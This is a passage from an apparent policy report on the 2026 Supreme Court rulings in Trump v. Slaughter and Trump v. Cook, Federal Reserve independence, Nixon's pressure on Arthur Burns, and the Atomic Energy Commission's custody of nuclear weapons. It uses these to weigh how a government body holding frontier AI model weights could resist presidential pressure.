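The decision itself covers only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service expects it to reach other commissions that make rules, decide cases or sue, and describes the clauses protecting their members as being on precarious legal footing. But Roberts declined to define the outer limits of executive power, and he set several groups aside:

- Bodies that Congress chartered without giving them any executive power. His examples included the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University.
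- Bodies whose work has traditionally taken place outside the executive branch. His example was the Federal Reserve, which the Court dealt with the same day.
- Judges on specialist courts such as the Tax Court, which sit outside the ordinary judiciary.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part, so five justices in the majority supported the reservations. The three dissenters would presumably support exceptions too, though they thought the majority had failed to justify them. Sotomayor asked why a tax judge might keep removal protection when Roberts had just classified agency rulings as executive. She also asked about bodies such as the labor board and the merit board, which spend most of their time deciding cases.

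The majority opinion also does not resolve whether Congress can protect lower-ranking staff from removal. Earlier cases allowed Congress to protect some officials who work under a department head, and career civil servants have their own safeguards against dismissal. But Roberts quoted Madison's description of a chain of dependence from the lowest officers up to the president, and the government's lawyer acknowledged at argument that its reasoning extended to those officials. In a custody body, engineers and guards would have physical access to the model, so a president who could fire them directly might be able to gain control of it without the members' approval.

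### Gorsuch's warning

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its effects. Congress had given independent agencies the power to write rules and decide disputes, as well as to enforce the law. It may have granted so much power because a president could not easily use it. Without removal protection, the president acquires all of that power, and Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have granted so much if it had known this would happen.

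Gorsuch thought the combination was more dangerous than any single agency. A company out of favor with the White House might survive an FCC investigation but could then face an FTC rule against one of its usual practices and a prosecution for an offense the Securities and Exchange Commission had just created. He had a recent example of how such pressure starts. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, unhappy with a late-night host's remarks, told broadcasters that they could do things "the easy way or the hard way".

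An AI developer could face the same treatment. A president who could not get a model from a custody body might threaten the company that built it with action by several agencies until the company asked for its weights back. Protecting the body's members from removal would do little to prevent this if the law let the developer reclaim the model on request.

Gorsuch also described a civil service change that affects staff below the commissioners. Rank-and-file federal employees usually have protection against dismissal, but the law excludes posts that involve making or advising on policy. In 2026 the administration moved tens of thousands more positions into that excluded category, including some at independent agencies. A custody body's technical staff might well advise on policy, for example by assessing whether a model was safe to release, so its statute would need to address their status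 explicitly.

Congress would struggle to take these powers back. It can give power away by a simple majority with the president's signature, but a president who wants to keep the power can veto a bill to reclaim it, and an override takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch called this a ratchet. A custody body would face a severe form of this problem, because a president who had gained control of it could veto any law to move the models elsewhere. Any safeguards would therefore have to be in the founding statute.

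Gorsuch instead wanted the courts to repair the damage by stopping Congress from delegating its lawmaking so freely, requiring clear authority for extraordinary agency powers, and moving more disputes before judges and juries. If a majority adopted these proposals, courts could strike down a statute that let a custody body demand models from companies under a vague standard such as the public interest, even if the body's members served at will. Roberts did not address the proposals, and no other justice joined Gorsuch's concurrence.

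### Sotomayor's objections and the replies

Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that Humphrey's Executor should have settled the case because it upheld the same clause at the same agency. Roberts answered that the 1935 Court had described an agency with no executive power, and nobody now claimed that the FTC fit that description. Sotomayor acknowledged that wording but thought it implausible that the justices of 1935 had misunderstood the agency, which by then already investigated companies, made rules and brought enforcement actions.

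Roberts has the stronger argument here. A decision that rests on a description of an agency is much weaker when even its defenders will not defend that description. But Sotomayor suggested that if Congress had later given the FTC too much power, the Court could strike down the extra powers and keep the removal protection. In a separate footnote, Roberts noted that the Court's practice has been the opposite, as in Seila Law, and added that the dissenters could argue against it in a case that raised the question.

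Her remedy would be far safer for a custody body, which could still guard the weights if it lost its power to sue or make rules.

The two sides also disagreed about how the founding generation understood the removal power. Sotomayor pointed out that Parliament had often restricted the English Crown's power to remove officials, and argued that the framers hardly meant to give a president more power than the king they had rebelled against. She also cited Hamilton's statement that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint". Roberts replied that "displace" might have meant "replace", and that by 1793 Hamilton counted removal among the president's executive powers.

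Sotomayor also relied on three early federal bodies that she considered at least partly independent. One of them, the Sinking Fund Commission, managed the national debt and included the chief justice and the vice president, neither of whom a president can fire. Roberts answered that a president could still have removed them from the commission, though they would have kept their main jobs. This reply weakens an otherwise attractive custody design, in which some keyholders owe their positions to someone other than the president. On Roberts's view, at least if the body exercises executive power, the president could take away their keys without touching their other offices.

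Roberts compared the long practice since 1887 to the legislative veto, which let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Congress had written nearly 300 such provisions over 50 years when the Court struck them down in 1983. Sotomayor thought the comparison failed because the legislative veto violated explicit rules on how Congress passes laws, while no clause of the Constitution gives the president an unlimited power to fire. She is right about this difference, so Roberts's argument depends heavily on the evidence from 1789.

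Roberts and Sotomayor also disagreed about how far each theory would extend. Slaughter's lawyers had proposed that courts uphold any reasonable limit on removal. Roberts objected that Congress could then put the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department beyond the president's control. Sotomayor replied that this had not happened in 90 years under the old rule, and that courts could still step in if Congress obstructed the president's own duties in areas such as war or foreign affairs.

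Her most practical objection was that a president who can fire members at will can also defeat party limits, fixed terms and a multi-member structure. She pointed to the FTC, which by then had two members. The majority said little about this, because in its view the Constitution required that presidents be able to do these things. She also rejected the idea that protected commissioners were beyond the president's control. Presidents already chose the FTC's chair and influenced its budget, and its priorities had shifted noticeably from one administration to the next.

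That last observation weakens her case a little, because if presidents could already change the FTC's direction within months, for-cause protection constrained them less than its defenders claimed. But setting an agency's general direction is easier than forcing a particular decision on members who refuse. Removal protection mattered mainly because it made such decisions harder to force, and a custody body would need it for the same reason.

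### After the ruling

Ten days after the decision, all three remaining members of the Election Assistance Commission had been dismissed or had resigned (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*). The law professor Jonathan Turley connected this directly to the ruling in *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission* (2026), writing that Trump removed the commissioners for failing to put voter identification and security measures in place.

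If Turley is right that the president removed the election commissioners for not doing something specific he wanted, their removal is closer to the situation a custody body would face than most of the 2025 firings. Slaughter and Bedoya lost their seats because they were out of line with the administration's priorities in general. But removing the election commissioners left no one on the commission to do what the president wanted, so he still had to find replacements.

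Courts applied the ruling to other agencies with little resistance. The appeals court in Washington had already ruled 2–1 against Wilcox in December 2025, six months before the decision in Slaughter. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, which set no precedent but left the appeals court's ruling in place. That suggests deciding disputes may not be enough to preserve a commission's removal protection, since the labor board decides many of them. Wilcox said she was disappointed for the workers and employers who rely on the board to be impartial.

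Three days after the decision, the Congressional Research Service set out ways Congress could respond. Congress could take back powers it had given to the commissions, abolish some of them or divide their work among other agencies. It could also require a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, before a commission acts, though the research service warned that such rules could slow agencies or leave them unable to act. All of these changes would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The Senate can act alone by refusing to confirm nominees, which could eventually stop a commission with a fixed quorum from acting.

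Within days of the ruling, the FTC issued a statement asserting that the law against unfair and deceptive business practices could override certain state AI laws, according to Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*. The commission acknowledged that its statute has no express provision to that effect. Branch observes that the statement closely follows the administration's AI Action Plan and its order against "woke AI" in government, both of which favor a more centralized federal approach. The chairman's leading role in Trump's AI task force since October is also consistent with the FTC following the administration's lead on AI.

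The ruling may not have caused any of this. The FTC had been without Democrats since the firings of March 2025, and the president's chosen chairman already ran it. Even a fully protected commission with a Republican majority might have adopted the same statement. But the firings clearly removed the chance of a dissent from inside the commission, which could have given states a head start in challenging such a weak claim to override their laws.

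## Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court allowed presidents to fire FTC commissioners at will. The same day, it refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve while her lawsuit continued. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, the country's central bank, sets short-term interest rates and supervises many banks. Trump had sent Cook a dismissal letter ten months earlier, but she kept her seat. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* concluded that the White House would gain influence over many economic rules but not, for now, over interest rates.

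### How the Fed is built

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts describes the Federal Reserve as a system with two layers, with the Board of Governors in Washington at the top. The president nominates the Board's seven governors, and the Senate confirms them for staggered 14-year terms, so a president who relied only on expiring terms could wait up to eight years for a majority. The president can remove a governor only "for cause". Congress included this rule in the original act of 1913, dropped it by accident in 1933 and restored it in 1935. The Treasury secretary and the comptroller of the currency, who both worked for the president, also sat on the Board until February 1936, according to the text of the law on GovInfo.

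The lower layer consists of 12 regional Reserve Banks, each owned by commercial banks in its area. These member banks elect some of their Reserve Bank's directors by ranked ballot. Some of the directors then choose the Reserve Bank's president, with the Board's approval. Five of the 12 bank presidents vote on interest rates at a time, alongside the seven governors. A U.S. president who had won over four governors would still be three votes short of a majority on rates. However, the Board can suspend or remove Reserve Bank officers, so those four governors might be able to change the regional votes too.

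The Federal Reserve Board sets its own budget and can charge the Reserve Banks for its costs, so neither Congress nor the White House can threaten its funding each year to influence a decision.

Congress did not limit how many members of the Board can belong to the same party. The law bars the president from choosing two governors from the same regional district. The president must also consider a fair balance of financial, farming, industrial and commercial interests, and at least one governor must have experience with small community banks. A president with seven vacancies could legally fill them all with Republicans. A party-balance requirement therefore does not explain why Cook stayed in office.

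### Why Congress gave up control of money

Central banks are the standard example of a credible commitment. Suppose workers and lenders expect prices to rise by 2% a year and set wages and interest rates to match. A government facing an election could create money faster and let prices rise by 5%. For a while, labor would be cheaper in real terms and employers would hire more. But workers and lenders who know the government can do this will expect 5% from the start and ask for higher wages and interest rates. The country then gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A promise to keep inflation at 2% is believable only if the people who would gain from breaking it don't control the money supply.

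The Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became nearly worthless. In 1780, George Washington warned that soldiers might mutiny. Roberts writes that Congress realized it would have "to tie its own hands". It created the Bank of North America, which was partly owned by the government but run by directors who answered only to private stockholders.

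Alexander Hamilton argued that the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791, needed private management. He thought that mere suspicion of political manipulation would weaken the bank's credit, and would do the most harm when the public most needed a sound bank. In *Cook*, Roberts similarly reasoned that the Fed needs to appear independent as well as be independent.

The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, shows how a president can defeat this kind of commitment without firing anyone. President Andrew Jackson could remove only a fifth of its directors, but its charter was due to expire. When Congress voted to extend the charter in 1832, he vetoed the bill, easily won re-election, and the bank ended. The country then went almost 80 years without a central bank. Roberts partly blames this absence for a series of financial panics, the last of which, in 1907, brought down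 about 2,000 firms and 130 banks. If Congress gave a body with custody of frontier AI an expiry date, a hostile president could likewise veto its renewal.

### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

President Joe Biden appointed Cook in 2022 to finish another governor's term, then to a full term ending in 2038. On 20 August 2025, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, William Pulte, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. Cook had taken out a $203,000 mortgage on a property in Michigan in June 2021, and a $540,000 mortgage on one in Georgia two weeks later. The letter alleged that she had promised each time to make the property her main home, which often brings a lower interest rate. Cook denies fraud. Pulte, unlike Cook, had no removal protection. His post had lost it in *Collins v. Yellen*, so Trump could fire him at any time.

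Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote online that Cook "must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter, the first attempt by a president to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. Unlike his message to the FTC's Democrats, the letter gave a reason other than policy: "deceitful and potentially criminal conduct".

Cook sued three days later. On 9 September a trial judge ordered the Board and its chairman, Jerome Powell, to let her keep working, and an appeals court declined to suspend the order. Justice Samuel Alito later observed that Powell and the Board had never tried to carry out the dismissal. This may have mattered because Cook still had her office and her vote, so she had less need of a quick court victory.

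The Supreme Court had suspended similar orders for members of the labor board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and that September it suspended one for Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC. In Cook's case, it left the order in place for more than nine months while it heard argument and deliberated.

### What the majority decided

The justices ruled 5–4 for Cook. Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined it. Roberts rejected all three of the government's arguments for removing her immediately because accepting any one would, in effect, have turned for-cause protection into at-will employment.

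The government first argued that only the president could judge whether there was cause. Roberts agreed that the president alone decides whether to remove a governor, but held that courts decide which reasons the law permits. The government had already partly conceded this by accepting that a court could intervene if a president gave no reason.

The second argument concerned what counts as cause. The government thought any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, if it went beyond a policy disagreement. Cook thought the term covered only ineligibility and the usual grounds of inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance, so nothing she did before taking office could count. Roberts found the government's test too lenient and Cook's too strict. He required a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how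 closely it relates to the governor's job. A judge should ask whether the reason really shows the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants someone "more congenial". Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

Roberts did not define cause any further or decide whether the mortgage allegations met the threshold. The allegations might meet it. Justice Clarence Thomas pointed out in dissent that such conduct would justify removing a bank's loan officer, and Cook helps regulate banks. But the alleged conduct predates her service, no court has examined the mortgage documents, and Trump demanded her resignation within minutes of the accusation.

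The government's last argument was that a court could not keep a fired governor in office during a lawsuit and could at most award back pay later. Roberts answered that courts have long protected people who hold an office while others dispute their right to it. This is probably the most valuable part of the ruling for a custody body, because a member who keeps voting can continue to refuse a release. But Roberts relied on cases about officials who still occupied their posts, so the ruling may give less protection to a member whom the president has already locked out and replaced.

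Roberts then decided the case on the narrower ground that Trump had given Cook no chance to answer the charges. Under two precedents from 1901 and 1903, an official with a fixed term and for-cause protection is entitled to notice and a hearing before removal. The president must explain the evidence, provide a way to respond and set a deadline, though an exchange of letters is enough. Trump's online demand did not meet even this standard, but Roberts added in a footnote that Trump could try again.

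The majority also held that the protection itself is constitutional, which Thomas disputed but the government did not. Roberts replied that the founding generation kept the First and Second Banks free of presidential control so that politics would not interfere with money, and that the Fed continues this tradition in a more complex economy. He did not commit to the same result if Congress gave the Fed new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

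### The dissents and the conflict with Slaughter

Only Roberts and Kavanaugh joined the majority in both of that day's removal cases. The three liberal justices would have upheld the FTC's removal protection too. The other four conservatives would have let Trump remove Cook for now, but only Thomas argued that the Fed's protection was unconstitutional.

Thomas attacked the comparison with the early banks. They managed their own property, he wrote, and did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy. The Fed's designers wanted to copy European central banks, especially Germany's, and one of them called the 1913 act "a most radical change". Thomas also listed powers of the Board that look much like those that cost the FTC its protection:

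| | FTC | Federal Reserve Board |
|---|---|---|
| Removal clause | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | "For cause", with no list |
| Example of a binding rule | What companies must file before a merger | Fees on debit-card purchases |
| Power over private parties | Orders and lawsuits with financial penalties | Fines of up to $1 million a day and bans on working in banking |
| Party limit | Three of five seats | None |
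| Fired member during the lawsuit | Out of office from September 2025 | Stayed in office |
| Ruling on the clause | Unconstitutional | Constitutional |

Thomas noted that Congress has expressly required notice and a hearing in dozens of removal laws other than the Fed's. One of them, the act creating the labor board, passed only a month before Congress restored the Fed's removal clause in 1935. He also objected that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer.

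Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, mainly objected to how the majority handled the case. The lawsuit was 21 days old when it reached the Supreme Court, and the record didn't include the mortgage applications. He would have issued a brief order in fall 2025 and let the lower courts develop the facts. He would have sided with Trump on the two questions those courts had addressed. In his view, conduct before taking office can be cause for removal, and a public office is not the holder's property.

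Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the majority should not have ruled on the Fed's constitutional status when the government had waived the issue. She found the result in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*, where Roberts had announced that any agency carrying out a law against private parties must be under the president's control. She asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it, and whether it might support other exceptions.

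Her questions are hard to answer from the opinion. In *Slaughter*, Roberts treated 140 years of laws protecting commissioners as too late to change what Congress had settled in 1789, yet in *Cook* he let a tradition from the 1790s grow to cover an agency that its founders would barely have recognized. The exception makes the most sense when the Fed buys and sells government bonds, because it then acts in the market much as a bank does. It makes much less sense when the Fed imposes rules and fines on private banks. Roberts let the protection cover those powers too, without explaining why they differ from the FTC's.

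The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule that presidents can fire senior executive officials at will. It suggests that the Court might look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection. That is the main legal difficulty for an AI body. Congress could also weaken the Fed's position by amending the statute, since it could specify narrower or broader causes for removal, change the hearing requirement or remove the protection altogether.

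### The second attempt to remove Cook

Trump responded to the ruling by promising to "take appropriate action immediately", but he did not act for more than three months. In October he set up a committee of inquiry and wrote that Cook "shall" attend a hearing at the White House in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The name may come from Roberts's opinion, which mentions that President William Howard Taft convened a "committee of inquiry" to assess whether he had cause to fire two customs officials.

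The committee will recommend whether there is cause to fire Cook. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) identifies its three members as Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's choice for labor secretary. PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026) reports that her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased". They have a point, since Trump chose all three members and had announced his conclusion a year earlier. But Roberts did not say that the people conducting the hearing had to be impartial, so a biased committee might still satisfy the minimum he set.

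On 6 November the Justice Department and Cook jointly asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). Eleven days later, Cook's lawyers released a letter refusing to take part in a hearing they called unfair. The administration had already warned that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" from her absence. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives 14 December as the new hearing date.

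By mid-November Cook had stayed in office for almost 15 months after her dismissal letter, while Slaughter had served at most six months after hers. If Trump fires Cook again, a judge will have to decide whether the mortgage allegations meet Roberts's threshold. Cook has so far won on procedure, so that decision would be the first real test of how much protection the word "cause" gives a governor.

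Kevin Warsh has since replaced Powell as chairman, which required no dismissal. When reporters asked Warsh in October whether he or the Fed would be involved in the hearing, he replied, "not to my knowledge". A second dismissal of Cook would also show whether Warsh would let her keep working until a judge ruled.

### Nixon and Arthur Burns

Governor Cook refused to leave, but in the best-documented case of presidential pressure on the Fed, the chairman kept his job and probably gave in. President Richard Nixon blamed his narrow defeat in 1960 on a weak economy and tight money. In 1970 he made Arthur Burns, a friend and White House adviser, chairman of the Fed. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he hoped Burns would independently come to agree with him.

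*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel 2026) draws on Nixon's secret recordings and the private diary of Fed chair Arthur Burns to document Nixon's pressure on Burns. In the fall of 1971, a year before the election, Nixon sent Burns a stern letter urging him to expand the money supply. Burns wrote that the president "will do anything to be reelected". By November, Burns was telling Nixon that he was looking after the money supply "properly". In February 1972, Nixon told an adviser that he would declare war on Burns if Burns did not "come around some".

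Burns never admits in his diary that he changed policy because of Nixon, but the Fed's decisions suggest that he did. Before the election, interest rates fell by more than economic conditions seemed to justify. The economists Christina and David Romer estimate that the unexplained easing in the last quarter of 1971 alone came to more than 1.5 percentage points. Of the 22 dissenting votes Fed officials cast on interest rates between Burns's arrival and the election, 20 were for tighter policy. After the election, 12 of 17 dissents were for easier policy.

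Most scholars Drechsel cites conclude that Nixon influenced Burns. The economist Robert Hetzel has proposed instead that Burns believed inflation came from causes such as the power of unions, not from monetary policy. Hetzel wrote before the diary became public and did not discuss the unexplained easing. Both explanations could be true, since a chairman who thought low interest rates did little harm would find it easier to oblige a friend.

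Legal independence didn't stop any of this. The for-cause clause was the same in 1971 as in 2025, and Nixon never had to test it. The dissenters were secure in their posts and opposed Burns openly, but they were in the minority. A custody body whose members are hard to fire could still fail in the same way if its chair and a majority of its members wanted to please the president.

### Estimates of what pressure does

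Economists have often measured the value of central bank independence by scoring each country's central bank for independence and checking whether the scores correlate with inflation and other outcomes. These comparisons can mislead because countries with independent central banks may differ in many other ways. Drechsel instead looked at changes over time in the United States, using presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 to find more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials. Nixon had 160 of them and Bill Clinton only six. In 92% of cases, the official was the Fed's chair.

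Contacts do not necessarily mean pressure, since a president might call the chair for advice in a recession. To separate pressure from other reasons for contact, Drechsel used a statistical model of how contacts, interest rates, prices, output and government finances move together. He defined a burst of political pressure as an event that raised the number of contacts, lowered interest rates and raised prices. Based on the evidence about Nixon and Burns, he also required that pressure explain more of the late-1971 jump in contacts than all other causes combined.

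In the model, ten extra contacts in a quarter lower interest rates by about one percentage point and leave prices about 4% higher after several years. Nixon met Burns 34 times in the second half of 1971. Half that amount is 17 contacts, which gives

1.7 × 4% = 6.8%,

so half of Nixon's pressure for six months would raise prices by about 7% over the following decade. An earlier version of the study, Drechsel, in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, put the figure at more than 8%. The model shows no clear gain in output or employment in return, which fits the theory that people come to expect the inflation.

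These numbers are rough. The calculation treats all 17 contacts as pressure. The model assumes that prices rise in the first two quarters, so only the size and persistence of the later increase are findings. At several points the middle 68% of the model's estimates are all above zero, which is a fairly weak standard of certainty. But adding evidence about President Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s produced similar results, so the findings do not depend on Nixon alone.

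The model also shows pressure under Presidents Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter and almost none under Clinton. Since the removal clause did not change, most of this variation must come from something else, such as the president's aims, the chair's character or the state of the economy.

The pressure of 2025–26 relied on public demands and a dismissal letter, so counting meetings would miss most of it. By one count, Trump met the Fed's chair only nine times in his first term. Cook says Trump used a "manufactured pretext" to remove her because she would not bow to political pressure over interest rates. Drechsel's main data end in 2016, so they can't show whether the recent pressure affected rates.

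### Protection from law and from markets

The Fed seems to have kept its protection partly because the justices feared how markets would react if it were lost. Kavanaugh wrote that even temporary doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies, and that he would not take that risk. Jackson warned that removing Cook immediately would signal that the Fed was vulnerable to political influence. The government told the Court that it did not dispute the importance of the Fed's independence. The Fed also had a better historical argument than the FTC, which lost its protection. The wording of the Fed's removal clause does not explain the different outcomes, since Thomas, relying on *Collins*, described "for cause" as weaker than the FTC's list of grounds.

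Attacking the Fed can also hurt a president through the markets, even if nobody wins a lawsuit. Lenders who expect inflation demand higher interest on long-term loans, so a president who attacks the Fed to make borrowing cheaper may make some of it more expensive. Drechsel found that political pressure raises inflation expectations more than an ordinary cut in interest rates does, and that prices rise more when newspapers report the pressure.

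However, this punishment can come too late to deter a president. In the same study, expectations reacted after a long delay and prices rose gradually over years. Nixon had already won re-election when inflation surged in 1973 and 1974. Trump made his demands in public, and the risk that investors would react badly did not stop him from trying to fire Cook or from starting again after he lost in court.

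After Trump sent the dismissal letter, a court order did more than the markets to keep Cook in her seat. Investors could have made her removal financially costly for the government, but they could not have restored her vote. The law is probably the main reason she stayed for 15 months, though concern about the markets was part of why judges and even the government's lawyers left that law in place. Neither the law nor the markets could have made Burns refuse Nixon if he did not want to.

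A custody body for frontier AI could copy the Fed's long terms, separate funding and outside votes, but bond investors would not be watching it as they watch the Fed. If its members quietly gave a president a model, interest rates would not rise in response, and the public might not find out for years. Judges considering its removal protection would also have no history comparable to the past century of financial panics to show them what could happen if they struck it down.

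## Civilian commissions and nuclear technology

A custody body would guard an object that other people want to use, rather than a set of decisions as the Federal Reserve does. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body that took over the country's nuclear weapons from the Army at the end of 1946. It handed them over to the armed forces in stages over the next 20 years. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides who may build and run a reactor but holds no weapons.

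### What the law of 1946 gave the commission

The Army had run the wartime bomb project, and one early bill would have let serving officers sit on the new commission's board and manage its staff. Congress preferred a bill by Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that the bill reflected fears that a military program would start an unthinking arms race, bypass democracy and make life unpleasant for scientists.

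The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission five-year terms, with one ending each year. The president could remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds as at the Federal Trade Commission. Three members made a quorum.

The act and an executive order also gave the AEC ownership of all the Army project's weapons and nuclear material, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The AEC designed, built and stored the bombs. A liaison committee represented the armed forces in its policy discussions, and a joint committee of the House and Senate oversaw its work.

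However, Section 6 of the act let the president order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". The commissioners had no vote on such an order, and their removal protection gave them no right to keep the weapons. Congress had designed the AEC to restrain generals and assumed that the president would be on the civilian side.

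### Truman keeps the bombs from the generals

At first, the Atomic Energy Commission had few weapons in its custody. When officials briefed President Harry Truman on the stockpile in April 1947, they left the number of weapons blank in their written report. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told him aloud that there were about 13. None was assembled, and no team was competent to assemble them. Wellerstein estimates that an atomic attack would have taken weeks to prepare.

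The Army, Navy and Air Force had two main arguments for taking custody of the bombs. They wanted one chain of command from the president down to the units that would fight, because a weapon under divided control might not be ready when needed. They also argued that crews could not rely on a bomb they had never handled, stored or repaired. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. The experts who inspected the bombs also found ways to improve them, so he thought custody and research belonged together.

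Wellerstein finds two other reasons in Lilienthal's journals. Lilienthal feared that the military was too eager to use the bomb, and he believed that an agency's first years fix its later powers. On 18 June 1948 he refused to compromise, although the first commissioners' terms were due to end that August and Congress did not extend them until July. A week later he conceded one point, that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

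The Soviet Union began its blockade of Berlin on 24 June. Truman sent bombers to Britain and West Germany but kept the atomic bombs in the United States. On 21 July the defense secretary, James Forrestal, asked him to transfer the weapons to military custody. All three services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the request. Truman refused. He said publicly that custody was "the proper function of the civil authorities", and told Forrestal that the existing arrangement was efficient and that the world situation also counted against a change. By Forrestal's account, he also said he might reconsider after the fall elections.

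The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had its greatest success as a custodian when it kept the country's most powerful weapons during a serious crisis, even though the armed forces had jointly asked for them. But it was the president who refused the request, so the episode is weak evidence that a commission could refuse one from a president.

### From casings to complete weapons

The military gained physical control of the bombs well before it gained legal custody. By 1950, at a storage site code-named Baker, 11 AEC employees worked beside about 500 military personnel, who assembled, inspected and guarded the weapons. The AEC did not have enough staff to do this itself and had no plan to hire more. This also undermined Bradbury's argument, since the soldiers were doing work he had thought they could not do. A custody body for AI that borrowed its guards and engineers from the National Security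 Agency would be in much the same position as the AEC, with legal custody but little physical control.

Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, separate from the casing that held the explosives and electronics. The AEC could therefore hand over casings without giving up a working weapon. In 1950, as war began in Korea, Truman placed casings in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The cores stayed with the AEC in the United States, and fast aircraft would carry them to the casings if Truman gave the order.

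That compromise lasted less than a year. The main decisions, with stockpile totals from the Department of Defense history, were as follows:

| Date | President's decision | U.S. nuclear weapons that June | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Truman leaves every weapon with the AEC | 56 | Civilian control and the link with research |
| April 1951 | Truman sends a few cores to Guam under Air Force custody | 438 | National defense during the Korean War |
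| September 1952 | Truman approves military custody of all weapons overseas and those needed for readiness at home | 832 | Flexibility and readiness |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower allows one core for each casing on ships and at bases that the United States alone controlled | 1,161 | Casings were useless without cores |
| August 1955 | Eisenhower approves wider dispersal but leaves the largest weapons in AEC custody | 2,280 | Readiness, limited by the AEC's objections |
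| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers the largest weapons already at military bases | 12,305 | Shared custody slowed the military down |
| February 1967 | Johnson transfers all remaining finished weapons | 31,864 (projected) | AEC custody no longer had a practical purpose |

Truman made the decision of April 1951 without consulting the commission. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, telephoned the White House after finding out that the Joint Chiefs had asked for nuclear cores. Truman saw him on the afternoon of 6 April but had already decided to approve the request. According to an AEC paper in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, which a White House aide forwarded in 1961, Dean regarded this as the end of civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. At least one of his colleagues already thought that AEC custody was "an empty concept".

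The commissioners did not always want to keep custody of nuclear weapons. By October 1954 the military had asked to deploy about 45% of the stockpile. The new chairman, Lewis Strauss, suggested that the AEC keep custody of weapons even after they reached military bases, but the commission eventually agreed with the defense secretary that custody should pass to the military. It objected only to giving up hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower compromised in 1955 by leaving the AEC custody of every weapon above 600 kilotons, roughly 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

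### Custodians who worked for the other side

The AEC had to post civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships at sea to keep the largest weapons in its custody. Within months, the Joint Chiefs complained that supply flights could not carry a core without an AEC custodian on board. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson added that a civilian's presence on a warship might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying, even with a good cover story.

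In 1956 the AEC agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships and during transport, and in 1957 it extended this to every base that held its weapons. The commanding officer of a ship or bomber base became the AEC's designated representative, so the officer who would use the weapons was also responsible for withholding them until the AEC released them. The AEC had given up its only independent observers at these sites, and the officers who replaced them depended on the armed forces for their careers. Wilson argued, perhaps correctly, that officers would obey AEC orders as faithfully as civilians would.

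Emergency rules further weakened the commission's custody of nuclear weapons. A practice alert in June 1955 had exposed potentially serious delays in authorizing transfers and notifying the custodians. The following spring, Eisenhower approved an agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and Department of Defense (1956) that made the transfer of every finished weapon automatic in a "defense emergency". Some senior military commanders could declare one without asking the president first. A 1960 revision restored a little central control by requiring an order from the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority and a secret code word.

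By 1961 the AEC held less than a tenth of the stockpile. In 1966 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring the remaining weapons, about 1,800 or some 6% of the total, to the military. They were kept at military storage sites, where AEC employees duplicated the work of military staff. The change would eliminate 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson approved it in February 1967, and the AEC and the Defense Department signed a final agreement that March.

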